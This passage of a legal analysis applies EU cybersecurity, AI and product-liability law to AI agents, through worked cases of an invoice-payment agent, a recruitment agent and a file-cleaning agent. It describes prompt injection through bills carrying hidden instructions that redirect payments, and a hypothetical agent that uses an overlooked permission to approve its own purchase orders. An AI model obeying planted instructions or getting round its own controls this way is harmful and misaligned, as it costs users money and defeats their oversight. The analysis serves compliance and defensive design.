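| Payment limit raised to 50,000 euros | Probably yes | Only if human oversight no longer matches the risk | Arguable, because the agent does the same job |
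| Memory that changes behaviour | Probably no | Possibly, if the change goes beyond what the provider planned | No, because nobody supplies a new version |

A security patch can change how the agent performs, as long as its sole purpose is to reduce risk. This allowance does not extend to a new feature bundled with the patch, because recital 39 treats the feature the same way whether it comes with the patch or separately. SCHUTZWERK says that even small conveniences, such as a persistent login or a diagnostics export, can matter because they may expose new tokens or data.

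The new model version is a difficult case because the vendor may not have made the change. If the model company replaces the model without notice, the vendor's own software stays the same, and a hosted model is probably not part of the product, so on a literal reading nobody has modified the product. The vendor must still keep its risk assessment up to date, so it should repeat its attack tests. If the vendor itself switches the agent to the new version, it has changed its product, and the test results determine whether it needs a new assessment. If 400 planted bills mislead the old model four times and the new one twenty times, but the payment program blocks every resulting payment, the agent is about as secure as before. If the model's judgement were the only safeguard, successful attacks would increase fivefold. Limits outside the model therefore also spare the vendor new assessments.

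A new tool usually gives attackers a new way in. If the vendor lets the agent open links in emails to download bills, the agent will read web pages that anybody can write. Recital 39 gives the comparable example of a new input element, which requires the manufacturer to check what users enter.

Even if raising the payment limit changes only one number, a successful false bill could then cost ten times as much. Under the Act, risk depends on the size of a loss as well as its likelihood, so an update that raises the limit is probably a substantial change if the vendor's assessment did not cover it. If a customer's bank caps payments at 20,000 euros a day, the agent could not pay a 50,000-euro bill, and its greatest possible daily loss would stay the same. But customers can lift that cap, so the vendor cannot rely on it.

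An agent's memory can change its behaviour without the vendor releasing an update. After a year of correct bills from one supplier, the agent might note that it no longer needs to send that supplier queries, and stop sending them. Recital 39 concerns updates that a manufacturer makes available, but this change happens on the customer's computer. However, the vendor built the memory and had to consider its effects before release. If the vendor did not, the original risk assessment was flawed.

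Orrick reports that manufacturers who make a substantial modification need not repeat tests for aspects of the product that the change does not affect. Modifying a product from before December 2027 also does not oblige them to bring the whole product into line with the Act.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. Drift here means a gradual change in an agent's behaviour during use. If they are right, companies will not be able to lawfully sell such agents for the Act's listed uses once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

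They find it difficult to separate adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. A provider can rely on the exception for planned changes only if it can tell them from unplanned ones. Other articles support their conclusion. Article 12 requires automatic logs, Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale. A provider that cannot trace what changed will struggle to show that it meets any of these requirements.

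Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for the recruitment agent. The agent might remember which candidates managers hired and gradually start to favour graduates of two universities. If it overwrites its memory after every task, the provider can't find out when this began or which applicants it affected. The provider then can't correct the scores or tell an authority whether the agent is still the system that was assessed. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit this kind of feedback loop, in which biased results influence later ones.

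The AI Act does not necessarily ban drift. Its definition of an AI system expressly allows for adaptiveness after deployment, and most drift is untraceable only because the provider kept no record. The provider of the recruitment agent could save a dated copy of the memory every night, log which copy each score relied on, and have the agent score the same 500 invented applications every week. If the scores moved by more than their normal variation, the provider could restore an earlier copy and review the affected applicants without needing to know why the model reacted as it did. A weekly test could miss a change that shows up only in unusual applications, but Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and does not require the provider to prove that the agent is accurate for every possible applicant.

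The argument therefore works more as a design rule than as a ban. The rule is hardest to satisfy when the drift comes from a hosted model that its owner changes without notice. The weekly test would reveal the change, but the provider would have no earlier copy to restore. Anyone building a high-risk agent should insist on a fixed model version.

### The support period and flaws in a rented model

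The support period is the time during which the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities. It lasts at least five years unless people are expected to use the product for less time, and longer if they are expected to use it for longer. When a customer buys the agent, the vendor must state the month and year in which support ends. If the vendor first sells a version in January 2028, support normally runs until at least January 2033. Model companies often withdraw hosted models after a year or two, so the vendor will probably have to replace the agent's model several times in that period.

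During the support period, the vendor must fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally provide security updates free of charge, and test the agent regularly. Orrick says the Commission expects a manufacturer to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than simply repeat the old ones. This matters a lot for agents because attackers keep finding new wordings, so testing an agent with planted bills from 2028 will be a poor guide to how it handles attacks in 2030.

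The vendor may stop fixing old versions if customers can get the newest one for free and switch to it without additional costs. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the final guidance as limiting these costs to burdens beyond what users can normally expect, such as "mandatory purchases of new hardware". SCHUTZWERK notes that ordinary testing and configuration do not count. It is unclear whether testing is still ordinary if a customer spends weeks checking that a new version of a payment agent behaves as the old one did. If the new version is a substantial modification, the support period does not automatically restart, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that the manufacturer must reassess the period.

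A vendor must still deal with a flaw in a model it rents. Suppose researchers publish a sentence that makes the model ignore its standing instructions most of the time. The model company may need months to fix this, but the vendor's duty depends on the risk to its customers. The vendor can tighten the payment program, switch to another model or, if neither is quick enough, release an update that turns off automatic payments.

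These repair duties end with the support period, but according to SCHUTZWERK the reporting duty does not. The vendor could therefore have to report an attack on a version that it no longer has to fix.

### What Article 14 requires the vendor to report

Article 14 covers two kinds of event. One is an *actively exploited vulnerability*. A flaw counts as one only if reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor used it against a system whose owner had not agreed. A researcher's discovery is not enough. SCHUTZWERK reports that, according to the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, even published attack code does not make a vulnerability actively exploited if nobody has seen an attack.

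An incident is *severe* if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it leads or could lead to malicious code running in the product or its users' systems. If an intruder copied customers' mailbox keys from the invoice agent's cloud service, the vendor would have to report it. A ransomware attack on a customer is not a severe incident if it cannot affect the agent's security.

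For flaws in third-party components, SCHUTZWERK suggests asking whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. These questions are hard to apply to a rented model. If criminals exploit the model through another company's chatbot, the invoice vendor has nothing to report. But if they exploit it through the invoice agent, the vendor should not avoid reporting by arguing that the model lies outside its product, because the agent's own program turned the model's output into a payment.

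The vendor reports once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the vendor has its main establishment. That team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the vendor sells the agent. The European Commission explains that the team can delay forwarding it for cybersecurity reasons in exceptional circumstances. The vendor must also tell affected users what happened and how they can protect themselves.

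Severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities both require an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). For a vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available.

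The reporting period starts when the vendor becomes aware of the event. The Commission considers the vendor aware once an initial assessment has established with reasonable certainty that an attacker exploited the vendor's own product or that a severe incident compromised it. A suspicion does not start the reporting period, but the vendor must investigate it without delay.

### A planted bill, step by step

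In this example, a customer still uses a 2025 version of the invoice agent, which takes the account number from each bill. A criminal sends a bill with hidden written instructions to use a different account.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 28 January | The agent pays 4,900 euros to the criminal | None; nobody has noticed |
| Monday 1 February | The real supplier complains, and the customer calls the vendor | The vendor must investigate without delay |
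| Tuesday 2 February, 11:00 | The vendor finds the hidden text and matches it to the payment in the log | The clock starts |
| Wednesday 3 February, 11:00 | The vendor has by now told all customers how to turn off automatic payments | Early warning due |
| Friday 5 February, 11:00 | The vendor sends its fuller notification | Notification due |
| Friday 12 February | The vendor releases an update that pays only confirmed accounts | None, if the 14 days already run from 3 February |
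| Wednesday 17 February | The vendor describes the vulnerability, the attack and the fix | Final report on the vulnerability due |
| Friday 5 March | The vendor describes the incident and its likely cause | Final report due if the attack was also a severe incident |

The cautious deadline is 17 February. ENISA's factsheet counts the 14 days from a "corrective measure", such as a patch, which would give the vendor until 26 February. But Article 14 also mentions mitigating measures, and turning off automatic payments is one. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) mentions mitigating measures too.

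The attack is probably also a severe incident, because it compromised the agent's most important function. The vendor does not need all the facts on the first day, because the guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, expects manufacturers to update their notifications "progressively" as they learn more. Article 14 sets no minimum loss for an exploited vulnerability, so the small loss makes no difference. If the attack exposed personal data, data protection law may require a separate notification.

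### When an agent misbehaves without an attacker

An agent can also get around its own controls. For example, the invoice agent might find that its accounting login can mark purchase orders as approved by an employee, a permission the vendor overlooked. It then approves thirty orders itself and pays the bills. All the bills are genuine, and no outsider is involved.

When a bookkeeping agent uses an overlooked permission to approve its own orders, the event is not an actively exploited vulnerability, because there is no malicious actor, and counting the product itself as one would strain the words. It may be a severe incident, because that definition doesn't mention an attacker. The definition covers events that harm the product's ability to protect important functions, and an agent that approves its own orders has defeated one of its protections. This broader reading seems better than one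 limited to attacks, because it follows the wording and because a criminal could use the same permission the next day. Someone could object that CSIRTs exist to deal with attacks and have little use for a report about a bookkeeping program that exceeded its task. No court appears to have decided the point.

If the agent pays the same bill twice, the vendor has nothing to report, since no protection failed. An agent that sends the payroll file to the wrong supplier is a borderline case. The vendor should probably report it if the agent lacked a safeguard that should have blocked the transfer.

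The AI Act's rule on serious incidents addresses such cases more directly because it covers malfunctions as well as attacks. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report an incident once they have established a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

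| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident | Serious incident under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker required | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Products | Those under the Cyber Resilience Act | Those under the Cyber Resilience Act | High-risk AI systems |
| Recipient | CSIRT and ENISA | CSIRT and ENISA | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |
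| Final report | 14 days after a remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification | No fixed date |

If the recruitment agent began to reject every applicant over fifty, its provider would have to report this under the AI Act, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment. If the invoice agent emptied a company's account, the same rule would not require its provider to report it, because the agent is not high-risk. The developer of the agent's model might have to report to the Commission's AI Office, but only if the model is in the Act's systemic-risk category and the incident is serious.

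### The first months of reporting

The reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the duty began, and Markovic (2026) confirmed the launch three days later in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of notifications since then, so it is too early to say how well manufacturers comply or whether anyone has reported an attack on an agent. ENISA must submit a first technical report on trends by September 2028 to the NIS2 Cooperation Group, which brings together the member states, the Commission and ENISA, but the Act does not require ENISA to publish it.

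The platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, although all the early deadlines depend on that time. cyberresilienceact.eu reports that ENISA has postponed that field to a later release and that the form for severe incidents records the time of detection instead. Manufacturers should therefore keep their own dated notes of when a suspicion became reasonably certain. According to SCHUTZWERK, ENISA also plans no programming interface for now, so someone has to enter each report by hand, even if an agent is being attacked through thousands of emails an hour.

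### Whether AI attackers make the assessment worthless

The whole system assumes that a product assessed as secure stays reasonably secure for a while. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds because AI agents find and exploit flaws. The paper is about agents as attackers, not as regulated products, but its argument would apply to the invoice agent as much as to a camera. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which makes security agents and sells the defensive product that the paper recommends.

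According to Mayoral-Vilches, the Cyber Resilience Act relies on four unstated premises:

1. Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
3. Exploitation is rare and distinct enough for people to notice.
4. Manufacturers can fix flaws about as fast as others find them.

According to the paper, the Act can still cope if the first premise weakens, because manufacturers can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. But if the other three premises fail, a product can become easy to attack without changing. Because the manufacturer has not modified it, nothing triggers a new assessment and the product keeps its CE marking.

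Among vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The share that attackers could exploit at or before disclosure rose from 19 to 54 per cent. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of planted flaws and 18 real ones, at about 152 dollars per task. In another experiment, an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their descriptions, but only 7 per cent without them. Both AI results come from older models, so they probably understate what attackers can now do.

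The speed figures have limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. They cover only exploited vulnerabilities, which are under one per cent of the total in recent data. Most of the fall happened before capable AI agents existed. The paper repeats the analysis with the EU's own vulnerability database, but 99.8 per cent of those entries also appear in the American catalogue, so the second analysis is barely independent evidence.

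Conformity still has meaning after release, because the manufacturer's duties under the Act continue beyond the first assessment. The manufacturer must update its risk assessment during the support period, test regularly, and fix what it finds. If it has reason to believe that a product no longer conforms, it must correct, withdraw or recall the product. A new kind of attack can trigger all of these duties even if the product has not changed. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities also applies to products "made available" on the market, and on the Commission's reading each later download makes the software available again. A vendor that keeps offering a version after learning of a serious flaw in it is therefore in a weak legal position, although Article 13 ties the manufacturer's duty to when it first places the product on the market.

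Mayoral-Vilches is more persuasive about what buyers can learn from the CE marking, which looks the same whether a vendor tests its agent every week or has done nothing since launch. The vendor's continuing duties also do little against an attack that begins before a fix exists. Whether the attacker or the vendor is faster, an agent with hard limits on its payments would lose less money before the fix arrives.

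As a remedy, the paper proposes that defensive agents test and repair products continuously, and that this become part of conformity. In its trials on two robots, Alias Robotics' product cut the share of goals an attacking agent achieved from 79 to 14 per cent on a humanoid and from 75 to 8 per cent on a lawn mower. A company's tests of its own product are weak support for a legal duty to use such products. The paper also acknowledges that a defensive agent can itself be attacked. Its more modest proposal, to assess products against a regularly updated description of what attackers can do, would be easier to justify, and harmonised standards could include such a description.

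### Enforcement and fines

If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an agent poses a significant cybersecurity risk, it can evaluate the agent and demand the vendor's internal documents on its design and vulnerability handling. It can then order the vendor to fix, withdraw or recall the agent by a deadline. If the vendor does not act, the authority can restrict or ban sales in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must follow it. Authorities can also coordinate checks of a whole product type, and these checks could one day include payment agents.

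An authority can act even against an agent that meets every requirement if the agent still poses a significant cybersecurity risk and also endangers, for example, people's health or the services of an essential organisation such as a hospital. Authorities can therefore respond when attackers improve faster than the requirements do.

The maximum fine for failing to report under Article 14 is 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for breaching the security requirements. But the Act's articles on surveillance and fines apply only from 11 December 2027. Although the vendor in the timeline above already has a duty to report in February 2027, it is hard to see how an authority could fine it under the Act for missing a deadline that month.

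The Cyber Resilience Act allows much larger fines for small vendors than the AI Act does. The AI Act's maximum for breaching the high-risk requirements is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, and for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A vendor with a turnover of 4 million euros could therefore be fined at most 120,000 euros under the AI Act for selling an unlawful recruitment agent, but up to 15 million euros under the Cyber Resilience Act for selling an insecure invoice agent. Authorities must take a company's size into account, so a fine near 15 million euros is very unlikely.

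## Who pays when an agent causes damage

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires the maker of a defective AI agent to pay compensation if the agent injures someone or destroys their property or private files, even if the maker was not careless. If the agent instead sends money to a criminal, the maker probably owes nothing under the directive, whoever the money belonged to. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act punish a seller but do not compensate the victim.

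### Which agents the directive covers

Article 4 counts software as a product, and under recital 13 this applies whether people store the software on a device, reach it through the cloud or use it as a service. The directive therefore covers a website-only agent, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out. It can also cover an agent that a company builds for its own use, because the company is a manufacturer under Article 4 and the directive applies to products put into service as well as those put on the market. If a bank's in-house agent deleted private documents that a customer had stored with it, the customer might have a claim against the bank as the agent's manufacturer.

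Information is not a product, and recital 13 gives e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" as examples of information. A page of plain-English instructions for an agent is probably information too. An agent sold as a folder of scripts is harder to classify, but it should count as a product, because the customer runs it and the damage comes from running it. If an agent that only gives advice tells its user to take a double dose of a medicine, its maker might also try to rely on this exclusion by arguing that information caused the harm. That argument is fairly weak, because recital 13 expressly includes AI systems and many of them produce only information, but a court will have to settle it.

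Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The student who gives away an email agent therefore owes nothing under the directive, even if the agent deletes half a million people's mail. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the exclusion ends if the developer charges a price or asks for personal data in return, unless the data is requested only for certain exempt purposes. If a company builds the free agent into its own commercial product, the company, not the student, is liable for the agent's defects.

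The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date. The old rules still apply to a version of the invoice agent from 2025. But if the vendor substantially modifies that version in 2027, the new rules probably apply, because recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning.

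### Who can claim, and from whom

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5 of the directive, which excludes companies. An insurer that has compensated a person can take over that person's claim, but one that has compensated a company has no claim under the directive to take over.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, usually the company whose name is on the agent. It is liable for its own work and for any defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. Components include "related services", which are digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The hosted model behind the invoice agent is such a service, and the vendor connected it to the agent. The vendor is therefore probably liable for defects in the model, even though the model is probably not part of its product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The results differ because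 the Act's test is who was responsible for developing the remote software, while liability under the directive depends on whether the manufacturer agreed to the connection.

A claimant can also sue the model company as the manufacturer of a defective component. The model company escapes liability if it proves that the problem lies in the agent's design. For example, it could argue that every model sometimes misunderstands which folder a user means, so the agent's vendor should have added a confirmation step. If both companies are liable, the claimant can demand the full amount from either one, and the two then divide it between themselves. A manufacturer can agree not to recover the money from a small software company whose component it uses. The agreement does not reduce what the injured person receives.

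A vendor is not automatically liable for a bad connector that the user adds to its agent, because under recital 18 a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. But Article 7 requires courts to consider how other products will foreseeably affect the agent, so an agent that lets any connector delete everything may itself be defective.

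If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the claimant can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a company that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching products. This works well for a robot shipped from a warehouse, but for an agent downloaded from an American company's website, there may be no such company, and the claimant may have to sue the American company itself. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. An app store can be liable on the same terms, but only if an average consumer would think that the store, or someone acting under its control, was supplying the agent.

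### What damage counts

Article 6 allows claims only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot drops a box on its owner's foot | Yes | Personal injury |
| An agent's messages cause a medically recognised depression | Yes | Damage to psychological health counts as personal injury |
| A home agent turns off the heating and the pipes burst | Yes | Damage to property |
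| An agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses for work and at home | Yes, if the laptop is not the defective product itself | Only property used exclusively for work is excluded |
| An agent deletes private photographs | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| An agent deletes an address book used for work and at home | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| An agent sends private emails to a stranger | No | A leak does not destroy data, though data protection law may give a claim |
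| A recruitment agent rejects someone because of their age | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| An agent pays a fraudster | No | Pure economic loss |

According to recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability under the directive. Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data.

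A claimant can still recover money lost through covered damage, such as a hotel bill while a plumber repairs the burst pipes. This can lead to odd distinctions. If an agent deletes the only copy of the key to someone's private cryptocurrency, the claimant can argue that the lost currency is a material loss resulting from destroyed data. If the agent sends the same currency to a thief, the claim probably fails because no data has been destroyed.

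Claimants in Austria have had to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves. The new rules remove this deduction, so claimants can also claim for smaller losses (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular buyer hoped for. The test concerns only safety, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes poor emails or sorts receipts badly.

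Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the agent and how people will foreseeably use it. An agent that its maker advertises as able to "tidy your whole computer" must be safe to use on important files. Under recital 31, a warning that the agent can make mistakes cannot make an otherwise defective agent safe.

A court must also consider an agent's ability to learn after release. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The manufacturer therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The claimant must still show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A home agent that learns to lower the heating at night is not defective, but one that learns to turn it off in freezing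 weather probably is.

Poor cybersecurity can make an agent defective too. If an attacker's email makes such an agent delete its user's private files, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the user (Article 13). The maker may owe less, or nothing, if the user was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have stopped the attack.

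Newer agents will often resist attacks better than older ones, but under Article 7(3) this alone does not make the older ones defective. A claimant therefore cannot rely only on showing that a newer model would have refused the attacker's instruction. Evidence that the maker left out an available safeguard, such as a confirmation step before permanent deletion, is stronger.

### Evidence and presumptions

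The claimant bears the burden of proof, but a private user can rarely explain why an agent did something, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This could include an agent's logs, test results and standing instructions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the model company holds the important logs, a claimant may therefore have a reason to sue that company as well as the agent's vendor.

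Article 10 also requires courts to presume certain facts:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The agent was defective |
| The agent breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
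| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The last one will probably matter most for agents, because recital 48 mentions machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

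#### Using a breach of the other two laws

A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can lead to a presumption that the agent was defective, if the requirement breached was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. For example, an agent might delete private files because its maker did nothing to stop emails from changing its commands. This is close to the kind of damage the Act's integrity requirement is meant to prevent, since it protects data and commands from unauthorised manipulation. A missing software bill of materials is also a breach, but it would not help this claimant much.

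This route is not available for every agent, because the Act's security requirements apply only from December 2027 and generally do not cover website-only agents. The user of a website-only agent can still claim, but may have to prove the defect another way. The Act is also little help if the agent deleted the files by mistake and not because of an attack.

A breach of the AI Act can help a claimant prove a defect in a high-risk agent. For example, if an agent controlling a lift's speed injures a passenger, a breach of the Act's robustness requirements could support a presumption that the agent was defective. So could the absence of legally required logging functions, which recital 46 of the directive expressly includes. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to lift agents like this one until August 2028. A breach does not widen the types of damage the directive covers, so an applicant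 whom a recruitment agent unlawfully rejects still cannot claim for discrimination under it.

Complying with either law does not prove that an agent was safe. The public may be entitled to expect more than the legal minimum, and Article 11 protects a maker only if compliance itself caused the defect.

#### How an authority record could help either side

An authority record, which lists what an agent may do and what enforces each limit, could help either the claimant or the maker. If it shows that the agent could permanently delete any file and that the only safeguard was a written instruction to the model, the claimant has good evidence of an unsafe design. But if it shows that deleted files stayed in a recovery folder for 30 days by default and that the user turned this protection off, the maker can argue that the default was safe and the user was partly at fault.

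A maker would probably gain little by choosing not to write a record that a claimant could later use. Under recital 42, a court can order a defendant to create new documents by compiling what it already has. The maker might then have to reconstruct the agent's permissions during the lawsuit, without the tests that could have supported its case.

### Defences and time limits

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 keeps this defence but largely removes it for software that the manufacturer still controls. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, so nearly every commercial agent stays under its manufacturer's control after sale.

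Suppose a file agent is safe when its maker releases it in March 2027, but in September the maker switches to a cheaper model and the agent starts to mistake similar photographs for duplicates. The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the March version was safe. The same is probably true if the model company changed the hosted model without telling the maker, because the model is a related service that the maker chose to connect.

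The maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but this ground does not apply if it supplied the update and the user did not install it. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a maker that stops providing them still risks claims. This risk can last longer than the support period under the Cyber Resilience Act. If support for an agent ends after five years, the maker can usually still technically update it, so a user could argue that the agent remains within the maker's control. The maker could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a program to stay safe long after its published end date. Recital 30 gives this reply some support, because it makes a product's expected lifespan relevant to how safe it should be.

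A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. What the maker knew doesn't matter. This defence won't cover damage from ordinary prompt injection, which researchers have documented widely. It might cover damage from a new kind of attack, but only until others discover that attack, because the maker normally continues to control the product. Member states can remove this defence for certain products.

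A maker cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person (Article 15). For example, a term that caps compensation at the subscription price has no effect on a claim under the directive.

The claimant must sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation also normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but a minor update does not.

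### An agent that deletes family photographs

Suppose a woman in Germany installs a commercial desktop agent in 2027, soon after its release, and asks it to free up space on her laptop. The agent mistakes 9,000 family photographs for duplicates and permanently deletes them. She has no backup. A recovery firm restores 6,000 of the photographs for 600 euros.

The agent is a product, its maker is the manufacturer, and the photographs are private data. If their owner had sold prints of some of them, she could not claim for those, because data with any professional use is excluded. If a free backup had existed, she would probably have no material loss to claim.

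Her argument that the agent was defective is strong. People may expect an agent that deletes files to ask first, or at least to keep the files for a while. She can support this with screenshots and the recovery firm's report, which should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order the maker to disclose the agent's log. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the log shows that the agent issued the delete command, the causal link is also clear.

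The maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that its terms exclude liability for lost data or that a later update introduced the fault. It has a better chance if the user had switched on an option that let the agent delete files without asking, after a clear explanation of the risk. A court could reduce her compensation for that, but it could also decide that the option itself was unsafe.

She should recover the recovery firm's 600-euro fee. She would probably get less for the other 3,000 photographs, though they matter more to her, because family pictures have little or no market value. Article 6 covers non-material losses, such as distress, only to the extent that national law compensates them. CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that Germany's draft law of September 2025 allowed compensation for non-material harm and gave pain and suffering as an example, which fits an injury better than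 lost photographs. She could receive only the fee even if she won on every disputed point.

### An invoice agent that pays a fraudster

Suppose that in January 2028 the vendor releases a version of the invoice agent that still takes account numbers from incoming bills. A criminal sends a customer a bill with hidden instructions, and the agent pays 4,900 euros into the criminal's account.

This defect would be easier to prove than the one in the photograph case. The design probably breaches the Cyber Resilience Act, the log records how the payment happened, and the criminal's involvement does not reduce the vendor's liability. But the claim fails if the customer is a company, because only natural persons can claim.

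A self-employed plumber who uses the agent is a natural person, but the money belonged to the business, and property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded. If a private person used a similar agent to pay household bills, their claim would probably fail too, because the payment is a pure economic loss.

The private person could make two arguments under Article 6, but both are unconvincing. The first is that the article covers damage to "any property" and money is property. However, the article requires the property to be damaged or destroyed, and a transfer only changes who owns the money. The second is that the agent corrupted the data in the bank account. But the bank's records accurately show a payment that took place, and the bank uses them for professional purposes. Recital 24 further weakens both arguments because it expressly refers to pure economic loss.

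ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also concludes that the directive makes sellers of agents liable as manufacturers but does not cover lost money. It reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

#### Losses on investments

The same reasoning applies to investments. A client cannot recover an investment loss under the directive, although Nannini and colleagues include it among the laws that matter to agent providers. Suppose an agent puts 20,000 euros of a client's private savings into worthless shares. The client is a natural person and the money is private, but Article 6 does not cover the loss because nobody is injured and no property or data is damaged.

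If the loss led to a medically recognised depression, the client could try to claim for the illness, including treatment and lost wages. The client still could not claim the 20,000 euros in lost savings, because the illness did not cause that loss.

Excluding pure economic loss makes less sense for agents than for products such as kettles. An agent with payment rights can lose its owner money directly, whereas a kettle rarely does so without first causing physical damage. The exclusion is reasonable in that such losses can spread widely from a single fault and companies can deal with them through contracts and insurance, but private users have little chance of negotiating better terms with a vendor.

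### Contract and national fault law

The directive leaves other claims untouched, so the company that paid the fraudster should look first at its contract with the vendor. If the vendor promised that the agent would pay only registered suppliers, it has broken that promise. But business software contracts often cap damages, and the directive's ban on such limits does not apply to contract claims. If the cap is one year's fees of 1,200 euros, the company would still lose 3,700 of its 4,900 euros. Before giving an agent a payment key, a company should negotiate a separate cap for wrong payments that is at least as high as the amount the agent could pay out before anybody noticed.

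Under EU rules on digital content, consumers can also demand that the seller fix a faulty program or reduce its price, or they can end the contract. These rules largely leave compensation for other losses to national law.

A claim under national fault law doesn't require a contract, but the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Countries treat pure economic loss differently. German law generally doesn't compensate such loss when it is caused by carelessness, unless the defendant broke a law intended to protect the claimant. French law has no such general restriction. The same wrong payment could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

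#### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault claims involving AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. Both individuals and companies could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

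The proposal would have given the defrauded company only limited help. The invoice agent is not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and a court would have presumed the causal link only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The link is usually not that difficult to prove with a complete payment log. The company would still have had to prove fault, and national law would still have decided whether it could recover pure economic loss.

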